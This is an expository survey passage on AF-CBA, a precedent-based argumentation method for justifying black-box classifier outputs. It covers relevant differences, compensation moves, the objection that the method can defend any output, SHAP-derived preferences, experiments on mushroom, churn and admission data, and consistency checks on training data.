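Take a precedent with facts X and outcome s, and a focus case with facts F. As before, pro and con pick out the factors for and against s. The sign \ means "without", and ∪ joins two sets. The *relevant differences* between the two cases are

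> D(X, F) = (pro(X) \ pro(F)) ∪ (con(F) \ con(X)).

The first part contains the factors that supported the precedent's outcome and are missing from the focus case. The second contains the opposing factors that are new in the focus case. Any other difference makes the focus case stronger for s, so it is not relevant. If there are no relevant differences, the precedent forces the same outcome in the focus case, because this condition is equivalent to the result model's test.

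The formula also applies to precedents whose outcome is the opposite of the classifier's output, with s as the precedent's own outcome. A factor that weakens the focus case for one outcome strengthens it for the other, so a precedent for granting a loan and a precedent for refusing one never share a relevant difference. If both precedents have relevant differences, neither set contains the other, and comparing the sets does not show which precedent is closer to the focus case.

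A precedent is *citable* if it has the same outcome as the focus case and shares at least one factor that favours that outcome. It is a *best precedent* if no other citable precedent's relevant differences from the focus case form a proper subset of its own. Suppose a classifier trained on a household's screen-time decisions outputs "allow" for a focus case in which the homework is finished and it is close to bedtime. Two precedents allowed screen time when both the homework and the chores were done, the first close to bedtime and the second long before it. The first is the better one to cite because the focus case lacks only the finished chores, whereas compared with the second it also has the late hour against it.

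Many precedents can tie for best because the definition compares sets of relevant differences by inclusion, not by size. A precedent with one relevant difference does not beat a precedent with ten unless that one is among the ten. Prakken and Ratsma tried the definition on data about mushrooms, phone customers and university applicants, and found on average 82, 77 and 106 best precedents for each focus case, so choosing which one to cite is rather arbitrary. Van Woerkom and colleagues instead take the precedents with the fewest relevant differences and, among those, the ones that match the focus case on the most features. On the same data, the averages fell to 5.6, 2.1 and 2.6. Van Woerkom and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat ad hoc. Counting differences treats every feature as equally important, which is seldom true.

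### Arguments, attacks and the grounded game

AF-CBA uses *abstract argumentation*, a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, to decide whether a citation survives the objections to it. In this theory, whether an argument stands depends only on which arguments attack which others, not on their content. Suppose Ann argues that a shop is open because its website lists it as open. Ben objects that the website is out of date, and Cleo replies that the owner updated it this morning. Nothing attacks Cleo's argument, so it stands and defeats Ben's. Ann's argument also stands, because Cleo's defends it.

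The arguments that stand in this sense form the *grounded extension*. To build it, one starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds every argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already included, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. The result is cautious, because if two arguments attack each other and no third argument attacks either one, the grounded extension contains neither.

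A game between two players can also determine whether a single argument belongs to the grounded extension. The *proponent* puts the argument forward, the *opponent* attacks it, and they take turns attacking each other's last argument. The proponent has the harder task, since each reply must attack the opponent's argument without being open to attack from it in return. A player who cannot move loses. A *winning strategy* for the proponent answers every move the opponent could make and always leaves the opponent eventually unable to reply. One can draw it as a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice. The argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it.

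### The earlier method, AA-CBR

The idea of playing this game with past cases came from AA-CBR (abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning). *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation* (Čyras, Satoh and Toni, 2016) illustrates it with Bob, who wants to know whether £800 to £900 a month is a reasonable rent for his spare room. The room is small and has its own bathroom, the flat is open-plan, and the building has a gym.

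AA-CBR starts from a default outcome, here that the price is right, and represents it as a case with no features. A past case attacks another if it has the opposite outcome and all of the other's features plus some more, unless a third case with the attacker's outcome has all of the other's features plus only some of those extra ones. The new case attacks every past case that has a feature it lacks, and so removes those cases as irrelevant. If the default case is in the grounded extension, the new case gets the default outcome. Otherwise it gets the opposite one.

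In Bob's records, one small room went for a price outside the range, while a small room with its own bathroom and a small room in an open-plan flat went for prices within it. The first case attacks the default, but the other two each attack the first, so the default stands and Bob's price is reasonable. This dispute is itself the explanation: small rooms go for less, but a private bathroom makes up for the size. If the records also held a small room with its own bathroom in an open-plan flat that went for a price outside the range, that case would defeat both of the cases defending the default, and the answer would change.

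Researchers are still developing AA-CBR as a classifier. *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024) adds preferences to it, and *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025) combines it with slot attention, a neural-network technique for separating an image into objects.

Prakken and Ratsma kept the dispute between proponent and opponent but gave features a polarity and allowed them to have many values. They also wanted a precise account of what winning a dispute establishes. Because AA-CBR has no polarity, it can discard the most useful precedent. Suppose a parent once allowed screen time when the homework was finished, even though bedtime was close and a younger sibling was asleep. This is an excellent precedent for allowing it on a night when the homework is finished, bedtime is close and no sibling is asleep, since the case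 for allowing it is now stronger. But AA-CBR does not represent a sleeping sibling as a reason against screen time, so it removes the precedent for having a feature the new case lacks.

### The moves

The proponent opens by citing a best precedent for the classifier's output. The opponent can then distinguish that precedent by pointing to supporting factors that the focus case lacks or to opposing factors that appear only in the focus case.

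The opponent can also attack by citing a *counterexample*, a precedent with the opposite outcome, unless the proponent's precedent has no relevant differences and the counterexample has some.

To answer a distinction, the proponent argues that the difference does not matter. Each answer also prescribes an edit to the precedent.

| Objection | Answer | Edit to the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A supporting factor is missing | *Substitute*: the focus case has a similar supporting factor | Swap the missing factor for the similar one |
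| A supporting factor is missing | *Cancel*: an opposing factor is missing too, which makes up for the loss | Delete both factors |
| There is a new opposing factor | *Substitute*: it resembles an opposing factor from the precedent that is now absent | Swap the old factor for the new one |
| There is a new opposing factor | *Cancel*: a new supporting factor makes up for it | Add both factors |

The proponent can combine answers, for instance by substituting one missing factor and cancelling another. The proponent can also give an empty answer, which asserts that the difference is unimportant without naming anything that makes up for it. The opponent has no move that attacks an answer, so the proponent cannot lose the game by making a bad substitution if it is on the list of permitted ones. Somebody has to draw up that list beforehand. Prakken and Ratsma do not specify what is on it, which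 is why they call their model "top-level".

The proponent answers a counterexample by *transforming* the cited precedent. If a series of edits removes all its relevant differences, the proponent can put forward the edited version. Repeating the original citation would not work, because two precedents with opposite outcomes and some relevant differences attack each other, and the proponent needs a one-way attack.

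### A trade-secrets dispute

Prakken and Ratsma's main example, from the domain of HYPO and CATO, concerns whether a defendant misused the plaintiff's trade secret. Three factors favour a finding of misuse: the defendant deceived the plaintiff, the defendant bribed one of the plaintiff's employees, and the plaintiff had taken measures to protect the secret. Three count against it: the information was obtainable elsewhere, anyone could reverse-engineer the product, and the plaintiff had disclosed the secret to outsiders.

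| Case | For misuse | Against misuse | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent c1 | deceived, measures | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | misuse |
| Precedent c2 | bribed | obtainable elsewhere, disclosed | no misuse |
| Focus case | bribed, measures | reverse-engineerable, disclosed | misuse (to be defended) |

Neither precedent forces an outcome. The focus case lacks the deception found in c1 and adds reverse-engineering. From the defendant's side, it also lacks the availability elsewhere found in c2 and adds the protective measures.

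The proponent cites c1, the only precedent that found misuse. The opponent has three possible replies, and a winning strategy needs an answer to each:

- *The defendant in c1 deceived the plaintiff, and this one did not.* The proponent substitutes bribery for deception, since both are questionable ways of obtaining a secret.
- *This product can be reverse-engineered, and that was not so in c1.* The proponent substitutes reverse-engineering for availability elsewhere, since either way outsiders could have got hold of the information.
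- *In c2 the court found no misuse.* The proponent transforms c1 by making both substitutions in it.

The transformation takes two steps. The facts of c1 are at first

> deceived, measures; obtainable elsewhere, disclosed.

Substituting bribery for deception gives

> bribed, measures; obtainable elsewhere, disclosed,

and substituting reverse-engineering for availability elsewhere gives

> bribed, measures; reverse-engineerable, disclosed.

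These are the facts of the focus case, so no relevant differences remain and the opponent has no moves left. If a court had actually decided this edited case for the plaintiff, that decision would force a finding of misuse in the focus case.

Anyone who accepts the two substitutions should therefore accept the classifier's output. Someone who disagrees with the output can see which claims to dispute. CATO supports both substitutions because it groups specific factors under more general ones, such as questionable means. A critic could still argue that deceiving the plaintiff is worse than corrupting an employee.

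The proponent could have used cancellation throughout. It would then argue that the absence of deception matters less because the information was not obtainable elsewhere, and that the bribe makes up for the possibility of reverse-engineering. Deleting the first pair of factors from c1 and adding the second produces the same edited precedent, but the user now has to accept judgements about the factors' weight rather than their similarity. One such judgement might rest on a preference for honesty over economic competition. The rules also let the proponent use the bribe twice, once to replace the deception and once to outweigh the reverse-engineering, unless the list of permitted answers forbids it.

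AA-CBR would handle the dispute differently. If misuse is the default outcome, c2 attacks it, and the new case removes c2 because the information in this dispute could not be obtained elsewhere. The explanation does not use c1, the plaintiff's best precedent.

### Features with many values

Some trade-secret factors are more naturally treated as dimensions. Protective measures range from minimal measures, through controlled access to the premises and restrictions on visitors, to restrictions on employees. Disclosure is measured by the number of outsiders told. Suppose that in c1 the plaintiff restricted visitors and told 20 outsiders, while in the focus case the plaintiff only controlled access and told 10. The two cases matched on protective measures when these were treated as a factor, but now the weaker measures in the focus case are a third relevant difference.

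The moves are simpler with dimensions. The opponent lists every respect in which the focus case supports the outcome less strongly than the precedent does. The proponent has a single reply, *compensation*, which claims that some of the focus case's advantages make up for the whole list. Here the proponent could point to the bribe and the smaller number of outsiders. The corresponding edit replaces the precedent's values with the focus case's on all the dimensions involved. Prakken and Ratsma call compensation rather crude. It records that the advantages are enough, whereas substitution and cancellation also indicate why.

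In this version of the model, a factor is a dimension with two values, so a factor can compensate for a weak value on a dimension and vice versa. Prakken's earlier 2020 version kept factors and dimensions separate and did not allow this. Neither version can handle a feature whose middle values favour one outcome and whose extremes both favour the other. Blood pressure is an example, since high and low readings both suggest disease.

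In one example from data on phone customers, the classifier predicted that a customer would stay. The best precedent was a customer who did stay. The new customer had been a member for three months less and had total costs $21 lower, and both differences made staying less likely. Four other differences made staying more likely: he was a man rather than a woman, shared the membership with a partner, paid $7 a month less, and paid by automatic transfer instead of mailed check. The output "stay" is forced if these four differences compensate for the first two. A user can judge that claim without knowing anything about the classifier, although it is not obvious why a customer's sex should offset a shorter membership.

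### Why the proponent can always win

Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent has a winning strategy from any best precedent if there is at least one citable precedent and every distinction has at least one permitted answer.

The proof follows from how the proponent's answers edit the precedent. To answer an objection about a missing supporting factor, the proponent removes that factor from the precedent by swapping or deleting it. To answer an objection about a new opposing factor, the proponent adds that factor to the precedent. Once the proponent has answered every objection, the focus case has all the supporting factors in the precedent, and the precedent has all the opposing factors in the focus case. The edited precedent therefore has no relevant differences from the focus case and forces the outcome.

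This gives the proponent a reply to every attack. If the opponent distinguishes the precedent, the proponent plays a permitted answer. If the opponent cites a counterexample, the proponent plays the edited precedent. Nothing attacks either reply, so every line of play ends after at most three moves.

The condition about answers is easy to meet, because an empty answer counts. Peters and colleagues point out that empty answers guarantee a justification for any output, and they exclude such answers when they use AF-CBA itself to decide cases. The condition about precedents occasionally fails in a small case base. Suppose a classifier output "misuse" in a dispute with exactly the facts of c2. The only factor for misuse would be the bribe, which c1 lacks, so the proponent would have no precedent to cite.

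### What the user has to accept

The proponent can win for almost any output, so a win is not evidence that the output is right. The useful information is in the assumptions the proponent relies on to win, and these depend on which outcomes the case base forces.

When the case base forces the predicted outcome and not the opposite one, the proponent cites a precedent without relevant differences and the game ends at once. The user has to accept only the precedent, the polarities and the a fortiori inference. In one of Prakken and Ratsma's examples, a classifier labelled a mushroom poisonous. A poisonous mushroom in the data matched it on 17 of 21 features, and the four differences did not make the new one any less likely to be poisonous. Every edible mushroom in the data had relevant differences from the new one.

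When the case base forces neither outcome, as in the trade-secrets dispute and the phone customer example, the strategy shows what would force the predicted outcome. This gives the user a reason to accept or question the output, depending on whether they find the substitutions or compensations plausible. To find out whether an equally good strategy exists for the opposite output, the user would have to run the game again with the outcome reversed.

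When the case base forces the opposite outcome, the proponent can still win, but a user who accepts the justification makes the case base inconsistent. Suppose a household's records hold two decisions. A parent allowed screen time at the weekend when the homework was finished, and refused it close to bedtime even though both the homework and the chores were done. A classifier now outputs "allow" on a weekday close to bedtime, when the homework is finished but the chores are not. The earlier refusal forces "refuse" here, because the child's case is weaker than it was then. The proponent can cite the weekend decision, but the focus case has no advantages over it, so the only answers left are empty ones, which assert that neither the weekend nor the late hour makes any difference. These answers edit the weekend precedent so that it allows screen time on the same facts for which the refusal forces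 "refuse". Prakken and Ratsma admit that this is a weak justification, but it does show the user that the output goes against the precedents.

An inconsistent case base can force both outcomes for the same case. In one example, a classifier predicted that a university would admit an applicant. The data contained an admitted applicant whose scores were no better on any measure and a rejected applicant whose scores were higher on all six measures. The proponent cites the first applicant, the opponent replies with the second, and the proponent wins by playing the first again as a "transformed" precedent that needed no changes. This win depends on the rules of the game and gives no reason to prefer one precedent to the other.

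### Which compensations to permit

Van Woerkom and colleagues show that one can state all this without a game. They prove that the proponent has a winning strategy from a given precedent exactly when either the precedent forces the outcome or the focus case's advantages compensate for its relevant differences according to the permitted list. The game is still a convenient way to present the justification, but its outcome depends entirely on the polarities, the choice of precedent and the permitted compensations. They note that Prakken and Ratsma permitted every compensation in their trade-secrets example and in their experiments, so the proponent could not have lost.

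A stricter list has to meet some reasonable demands. For instance, if certain advantages compensate for a weakness, they should still do so when further advantages are added. Van Woerkom and colleagues also find a flaw in how the original model represents compensation. Suppose the question is whether an offender is at high risk of reoffending, and youth and previous offences both point to high risk. The precedent is a 45-year-old with four previous offences who was judged high-risk, and the focus case is a 50-year-old with five. It seems reasonable to treat the five-year age gap as too small to matter. But the original model lists compensations using only the focus case's values, so the entry would have to be that five previous offences make up for being 50. That entry would also apply if the offender in the precedent had been 20. To avoid this, van Woerkom and colleagues define compensation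 as a relation between whole cases, so that it can take the size of the gap into account.

Peters and colleagues fill in the list with preferences between sets of features, which they can derive from data. They use SHAP, a technique that scores how much each feature contributes to a classifier's outputs. In the simplest version, one set of features outweighs another if its total score is more than three times as high. In their example, a fictional classifier labels incidents as terrorism. The precedent had 15 casualties and sophisticated weapons, while the focus case had three casualties and crude weapons. The example assumes that more casualties point towards terrorism and sophisticated weapons towards organised crime. The proponent argues that the cruder weapons compensate for the fewer casualties. Because these preferences rank features and not amounts, the proponent could make the same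 argument whether the precedent had four casualties or four hundred.

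## Whether such a justification explains the classifier

AF-CBA uses a classifier's output but no information about how the classifier produced it. Suppose two banks each train a classifier on the same records of old loan applications. Both classifiers refuse the same applicant, one because of her low income and the other because of her postcode. The application, the output and the precedents are identical, so AF-CBA gives both refusals the same justification. The applicant learns how her refusal fits earlier decisions, but not that one of the banks refused her because of her postcode.

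### Explanation, explication and justification

At the 2023 seminar where Canavotto presented the robot childminder, a working group that included her and Prakken tried to sort out what researchers mean by explaining an AI system. Ciabattoni and colleagues report that the members disagreed about exact definitions but agreed on a preliminary set:

- *Explanation* concerns how a system got from an input to a decision, and what caused the decision.
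- *Explication* makes a user understand how the system behaves.
- *Justification* finds an argument, after the fact, that a decision is reasonable or normatively acceptable.

An explanation of the second bank's refusal would have to mention the postcode, which is why the group considered explanation important for detecting bias. An explication might be that the classifier rarely approves people who have been in their job for less than a year, which could be true and useful to the applicant without revealing how the classifier works. A justification would be an argument that refusing her is reasonable given the bank's past decisions, and it could be a good argument even though the classifier used the postcode.

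The group's example was a system that predicts whether a patient will be alive in five years. The group suggested comparing why the system predicted survival with why it is reasonable to expect survival, to judge whether the system is trustworthy. With a black box, only the second answer is available, so the comparison is impossible. For decisions governed by norms, the group added the task of verifying that the system reached them without violating any norm. AF-CBA can show that a refusal agrees with the precedents, but not that the classifier ignored something the law required it to ignore.

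Prakken and Ratsma call AF-CBA an explanation model, but they accept most of this. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, they write that AF-CBA shows how a different, more interpretable model can justify the classifier's output, and that this justification may deviate completely from how the classifier works. They add that when the precedents do not force the classifier's output, either model could be the one that is wrong.

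AF-CBA comes closer to explication when the precedents are the classifier's own earlier outputs instead of its training labels. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) evaluates this approach for use when the labelled data are unavailable. A citation then shows that the classifier gave the same output in an earlier case, which is a fact about its behaviour. However, it gives less reason to accept the output than citing a training label would, since the earlier output may itself have been wrong.

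### What feature attribution offers instead

Other methods start from the classifier's behaviour. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the outputs change, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, which Peters and colleagues used to rank features, averages each feature's contribution over all possible subsets of the other features.

In an invented example, a screen-time classifier gives "allow" a score of 0.5 when it has no information about the evening. The score is 0.8 given only that the homework is finished, 0.3 given only that bedtime is close, and 0.7 given both. The finished homework adds 0.3 on its own and 0.4 when bedtime is already included, so SHAP assigns it the average, 0.35. The close bedtime subtracts 0.2 on its own and 0.1 when the homework is already included, so SHAP assigns it −0.15. Added to the starting score of 0.5, the two contributions give 0.7.

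Another classifier could also output "allow" but have quite different SHAP scores, so the scores carry information about the classifier that an AF-CBA justification lacks. In the example of the two banks, they could reveal the postcode's influence. But the scores are only a summary. The figure of 0.35 does not show that the homework counted for more when bedtime was close, nor does it settle whether finished homework *should* outweigh a late hour.

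Prakken and Ratsma see the advantage of precedents as context, since a user can compare the case with others and ask why it received one outcome and not the other. The two kinds of method can be used to answer different questions, so a bank that wanted to check a refusal thoroughly would have reason to use both.

### The objection that AF-CBA can defend anything

AF-CBA might fail even as a justification. The argument for this has four premises:

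1. The proponent may answer any objection with an empty compensation, which asserts that the focus case's weaknesses do not matter.
2. AF-CBA can therefore defend any output for which a citable precedent exists, even if the precedents force the opposite outcome.
3. If a method can defend bad outputs as well as good ones, the fact that it has defended an output is no reason to accept it.
4. A justification must give some reason to accept what it justifies.

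A win for the proponent therefore does not justify the output. The first two premises describe the rules of the game and what Prakken and Ratsma proved about it, and the fourth fits the working group's definition.

In their reply, they accept the third premise too, but argue that the assumptions behind the win matter, rather than the win itself. A user who finds those assumptions unreasonable can reject the output.

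This is a good defence of AF-CBA as a tool for criticising outputs, but it gives up part of the claim that AF-CBA justifies them. The method shows that an output follows from a precedent if particular differences between the cases do not matter. It can show the same for bad outputs, so the user has to judge whether those differences matter. The defence succeeds only if justifying bad outputs tends to require visibly worse assumptions and users can recognise them.

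Forbidding empty compensations would not exclude other bad assumptions, which are harder to recognise. Suppose a parent once allowed screen time when the homework and chores were done and nothing counted against it. On another evening the parent refused because bedtime was close, although the homework and chores were done and it was the weekend. Now the homework is unfinished, the chores are done, it is the weekend, bedtime is close, the child has already had two hours, and a younger sibling is asleep. The second precedent forces "refuse". If the classifier outputs "allow", the proponent can still cite the first precedent and claim that the weekend makes up for everything else, which is absurd but not an empty compensation.

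A parent would see that at once. It is harder to judge whether the colour of a mushroom's spores makes up for the shape of its cap, and most people could not confidently accept or reject such a claim.

### Tests on mushrooms, phone customers and applicants

Prakken and Ratsma's experiments give some evidence on how informative the justifications are. They used data on mushrooms (Mushroom), phone customers (Churn) and university applicants (Admission). They took each case in turn as the focus case, with its true label as the output to defend and all other cases as possible precedents. They called a justification *trivial* if the cited precedent had no relevant differences from the focus case and therefore forced the output.

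| Full data sets | Mushroom | Churn | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,124 | 7,032 | 500 |
| Average number of best precedents | 82 | 77 | 106 |
| The same, non-trivial cases only | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| Share of cases with a trivial justification | 99.8% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

The large averages in the second row matter less than they seem to, because precedents with no relevant differences from the focus case all tie for best, and any one of them is enough to force the output. The choice matters more in non-trivial cases, where each precedent has its own differences and the user has to accept different compensations. The averages are much lower there, but a user who sees one of 19 possible justifications still has no reason to prefer it to the other 18. The low average for mushrooms is also less reliable, because it is based on only about 14 mushrooms. In a random sample of 500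 mushrooms, which left more cases without a forcing precedent, the average for non-trivial cases was 40.

Prakken and Ratsma would prefer fewer trivial justifications, because these don't use AF-CBA's method for discussing differences between cases. For a user, however, a precedent that forces the output is the strongest support AF-CBA can provide. It is more worrying if wrong outputs also receive this support.

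To find out, they trained several ordinary classifiers and ran AF-CBA on the outputs of the best one for each data set. They left out the mushroom data set, which several classifiers labelled without error. The table gives the share of outputs that had a trivial justification.

| Data | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Churn, sample of 500 | 75.6% | 59.3% |
| Churn, full | 96.9% | 93.5% |
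| Admission | 95.1% | 68.8% |

In the Admission data, the lack of a forcing precedent is a useful warning that an output may be wrong, since about 31 per cent of the wrong outputs lacked one, compared with 5 per cent of the correct ones. The 31 per cent figure is rather uncertain because the classifier made few mistakes on these 500 applicants. In the full Churn data, the warning is nearly worthless because almost every wrong output had a forcing precedent. Those data are so inconsistent that precedents often force both outcomes.

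This is a serious problem for the reply that users can reject the assumptions, because a trivial justification contains no compensation to reject. The user sees a customer who stayed although the case for staying was no stronger than in the new case. Unless the system also shows precedents on the other side, the user has no sign that anything is wrong. Prakken and Ratsma suggest showing cases with the opposite outcome even when the game does not require it, and the Churn results make that seem necessary.

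The same results bear on a criticism by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She argues that a separate explanation system must predict less accurately than the black box, since otherwise it could replace the black box, and that it may therefore distract users from correct outputs. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models that people can interpret directly. Prakken and Ratsma answer that AF-CBA makes no predictions and only builds arguments for the classifier's predictions. That answers the criticism as she puts it, but a system that always builds arguments for the classifier's predictions can make users trust the wrong ones.

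#### Empty compensations and the size of the justifications

Prakken and Ratsma also counted how often the proponent needed an empty compensation. Of 1,500 sampled focus cases, 500 from each data set, 344 had no trivial justification. In 267 of these, none of the best precedents required an empty compensation. In 76 some of them did, and in one case all of them did. Prakken and Ratsma find this encouraging, but the tests permitted every compensation, so a single advantage over the precedent was enough to avoid an empty one. The counts show that the proponent nearly always has some advantage to cite, but they don't show whether citing it is sensible.

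Prakken and Ratsma gave examples of justifications but did not measure their size systematically, which Peters and colleagues took up in 2026. The justification for one mushroom lists 21 features of two mushrooms side by side, and the one for an applicant compares three people on seven measures. The phone customer example is easier to read because it lists only the six differences. Prakken and Ratsma conclude that the method needs to use fewer features, and mention autoencoders, neural networks that compress data, as one way to reduce them.

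### How far justification may go beyond forcing

Van Woerkom and colleagues give a definition that makes the objection more precise. Write p ⪯ f if precedent p forces the outcome of focus case f. In their account, a *justification relation*, written ⊑, is any relation between cases that satisfies

> if p ⪯ f, then p ⊑ f.

A precedent therefore justifies every outcome it forces, and may justify others. In van Woerkom and colleagues' example about reoffending, a high-risk judgement on a 25-year-old with four previous offences does not force the same judgement on a 30-year-old with five, but it may justify that judgement to someone who gives previous offences more weight than age.

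The definition allows a wide range of standards for justification. At one extreme, justification is the same as forcing, and a consistent case base can never justify both outcomes for the same case. At the other extreme, every precedent justifies its own outcome in every new case, and the objection applies in full. Prakken and Ratsma's experiments were close to this second extreme, since the only other requirement was that the precedent be a best one. How much a justification is worth therefore depends on which standard someone chooses.

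Van Woerkom and colleagues consider some general conditions that could narrow the choice. One is that advantages which compensate for several weaknesses should also compensate for fewer of them, which is hard to dispute. Another is that if one set of advantages makes up for one weakness and a second set makes up for another, both sets together should make up for both weaknesses. This is more doubtful, because the two sets may be the same. A parent might think that the weekend makes up for a late hour or for unfinished chores, yet refuse when the hour is late and the chores are unfinished. The condition would rule out that combination of judgements. General conditions like these cannot replace judgements about particular features.

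### Requiring a reason for each compensation

*Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) requires an argument for each compensation that the proponent uses. Let W be the set of dimensions on which the focus case is worse than the precedent, and let B be a set of dimensions on which it is better. The proponent may claim that B compensates for W only if B is preferred to W.

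In one version of the terrorism example, the focus case has ten casualties and the precedent has five, but the focus case also involves more sophisticated weapons, which count against classifying it as terrorism. An expert might say that casualties outweigh the type of weapon if there were at least four casualties. The focus case meets that condition, so the proponent may claim that the casualties compensate for the weapons.

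Preferences can have exceptions, and those exceptions can have exceptions too. The expert might withdraw the preference when the weapons are extremely sophisticated, then restore it when the attack causes 30 or more casualties. Experts can also contradict each other. A second argumentation framework represents these disagreements as arguments and attacks between them, and the proponent may use only the compensations in that framework's grounded extension.

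Even an empty compensation can now have a reason behind it. Peters and colleagues imagine an expert who holds that casualties and weapons do not matter when classifying an incident in Belfast in 1969. Recording that preference gives the user a specific claim about Belfast to question, rather than a bare assertion that the differences are unimportant. The objection to empty compensations is therefore best understood as an objection to compensations that have no reason behind them.

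#### Inferring preferences from data

Experts may not have such preferences ready, so Peters and colleagues also show how to infer them:

1. A program called RIPPER learns if-then rules from the data. One of its rules covers bombings in 2013 and 2014 by fewer than two attackers.
2. For the cases that meet a rule's conditions, the method squares the dimensions' SHAP scores for the black box, averages them over the cases, and adds them up for each set of dimensions.
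3. Under the rule's conditions, B outweighs W if its total is larger by more than a chosen margin δ, relative to the total for W:

> (total for B − total for W) / total for W > δ.

Adding the scores of closely correlated dimensions can count the same contribution twice, so a further argument blocks a preference if the favoured set contains such dimensions.

They tried this on the Global Terrorism Database, with a classifier that predicted whether an incident was a suicide attack. RIPPER produced 56 stable rules. In the cases covered by the rule about bombings, the number of terrorists killed and the year together scored 5.85, while the number of people wounded and the size of any ransom together scored 0.34. The first pair may therefore compensate for the second.

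The experiment measured how many preferences the method generates and how many dimensions they contain. It did not test whether the justifications separate right outputs from wrong ones better than before. Peters and colleagues note that adding unconditional preferences for the empty set would restore the guarantee of a justification for every output, but this would also restore the objection. Leaving these preferences out does not fully remove the objection. In 2026, Peters and colleagues used AF-CBA without empty compensations to classify cases, and it could still justify both outcomes in many of them.

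#### What becomes opaque again

When experts supply the preferences, a user can trace a justification back to claims that somebody is prepared to defend. Inferred preferences are harder to examine. The 56 rules allowed up to 115,192 preferences, and Peters and colleagues concede that nobody could realistically inspect them all, although people could inspect the rules and the strongest preferences. In their 2026 study, they acknowledge that automatic discovery leaves part of the process a black box.

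A high SHAP score also means only that a dimension influenced the classifier, which is no reason to think that the dimension *ought* to compensate for anything. In the earlier example of the bank whose classifier relies on postcodes, SHAP gives the postcode a high score, so the inferred preferences may let a favourable postcode compensate for a low income. AF-CBA could then defend a loan to a poor applicant from a rich district by appealing to the bias that produced the output.

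The same feature has an advantage, because the justification would now mention the postcode. A user might then notice the bias, and the two banks from the start of this section could receive different justifications. Peters and colleagues chose SHAP scores from the black box partly to tie the justification more closely to the classifier. This makes the justification more informative about the classifier but less useful as an independent check on it, while preferences from experts have the opposite effect. A bank could run the game with each kind of preference and look closely at any output it can defend only with those derived from the classifier.

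### Justifications and rationalisations

Van Woerkom and colleagues warn that a justification which does not reflect the real reasons for an output risks becoming a rationalisation. They conclude that the orderings, compensations and choice of precedent must be faithful to the black box's rationale. This is necessary if the justification is to serve as an explanation, but not if it is only meant to show that the output is acceptable, since a decision can be acceptable whatever caused it. The harm comes from confusing these purposes, as when a bank refuses a loan and then presents an argument constructed after the decision as its reason.

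In the reason model, a judge's stated ground constrains later decisions, regardless of what motivated the judge. AF-CBA places no such constraint on the classifier. Even after a justification in which long employment makes up for a low income, the classifier may reject the next applicant with the same income and an even longer employment record.

A bank could supply part of the missing commitment by adding the edited precedent to the case base whenever its staff accept a justification. The case base would then show when a later output contradicted that precedent. The classifier could still produce such outputs, but the bank would have to explain why it followed them.

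### Evidence from human users

Prakken and Ratsma assess AF-CBA against the view that good explanations select the most relevant points, show why another outcome did not occur, and take account of what the user already believes. They argue that AF-CBA partly meets this standard because it presents only relevant differences and deals with counterexamples, and that users might one day be able to add their own values to the dispute. Empirical tests are needed to determine whether AF-CBA helps anyone.

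There is little evidence so far on whether people understand these justifications. Ratsma's 2020 master's thesis, *Unboxing the Black Box using Case-Based Argumentation*, included a user experiment. The 2022 article, which adapted its computer experiments from the thesis, reports no tests of understanding and calls for studies with human users. In 2026, Peters and colleagues still saw a need for a systematic user study.

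Prakken and Ratsma cite a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues on other case-based explanations. It suggests that people may see a decision as less just when the explanation is case-based than when it takes another form. Prakken and Ratsma point out that the study did not test understanding, and that people might judge such decisions more harshly because they understand them better. If so, a lower rating would count in the method's favour, so a study of AF-CBA should not rely on whether users like the justifications or consider them fair.

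Measuring how well users tell right outputs from wrong ones would be more informative. Loan officers could review a mixture of both, with one group seeing only the output, a second seeing the output with SHAP scores, and a third seeing the output with an AF-CBA justification. If AF-CBA works as intended, the third group should reject more of the wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones. The mixture should include wrong outputs with trivial justifications, since these are the most likely to mislead.

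A second test could check whether people mistake a justification for an explanation. After reading several justifications, users would predict the classifier's output for slightly altered applications and say how confident they were. Users who became more confident but no more accurate would have mistaken an argument supporting the output for an account of how the classifier works.

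## Checking training data for inconsistent decisions

In the experiments on phone customers, almost every wrong output had a forcing precedent because the customer records contradict one another so often. Anyone who wants to cite training examples as precedents therefore has reason to look for contradictions first. Based on the definition of a consistent case base, they can search for pairs in which one case received an outcome and the other, though stronger for that outcome, received the opposite one.

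### Comparing two rows

Suppose a bank's records list each loan applicant's income and years in their current job, and a higher value of either favours a loan.

| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £30,000 | 4 | granted |
| B | £34,000 | 6 | refused |

Applicant B was stronger on both counts, so granting A's loan requires granting B's. The bank refused B, so the two decisions are inconsistent. Refusing B also requires refusing A, so the test cannot show which decision was the mistake. If B had been in the job for only three years, each applicant would have been stronger in one respect, and the decisions would not conflict.

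A search for duplicate rows with different labels would miss this pair. The consistency test also finds such duplicates, since two identical cases are each at least as strong as the other. AA-CBR, which gives features no polarity, treats only these duplicates as conflicts. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* describes this as a disadvantage because AA-CBR misses conflicts like the one between A and B.

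Inconsistency also differs from prediction error. An error is a mismatch between a classifier's output and the case's label, whereas the consistency test compares labels with each other and needs no classifier. A classifier could learn to grant A's loan and refuse B's without making an error on either. In the mushroom data, several classifiers labelled every mushroom correctly, although about 1 per cent of the mushrooms were inconsistent with others.

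### Prakken and Ratsma's measurements

Prakken and Ratsma counted a case as consistent if no other case forced the opposite outcome for it. They also recorded how many cases they had to remove, removing the most inconsistent first, to eliminate all conflicts.

| Data | Cases | Consistent | Removed to restore consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom, sample | 500 | 98.6% | 1 (0.2%) |
| Mushroom, full | 8,124 | 98.8% | 26 (0.3%) |
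| Churn, sample | 500 | 84.2% | 28 (5.6%) |
| Churn, full | 7,032 | 48.4% | 798 (11.35%) |
| Admission | 500 | 79.8% | 16 (3.2%) |

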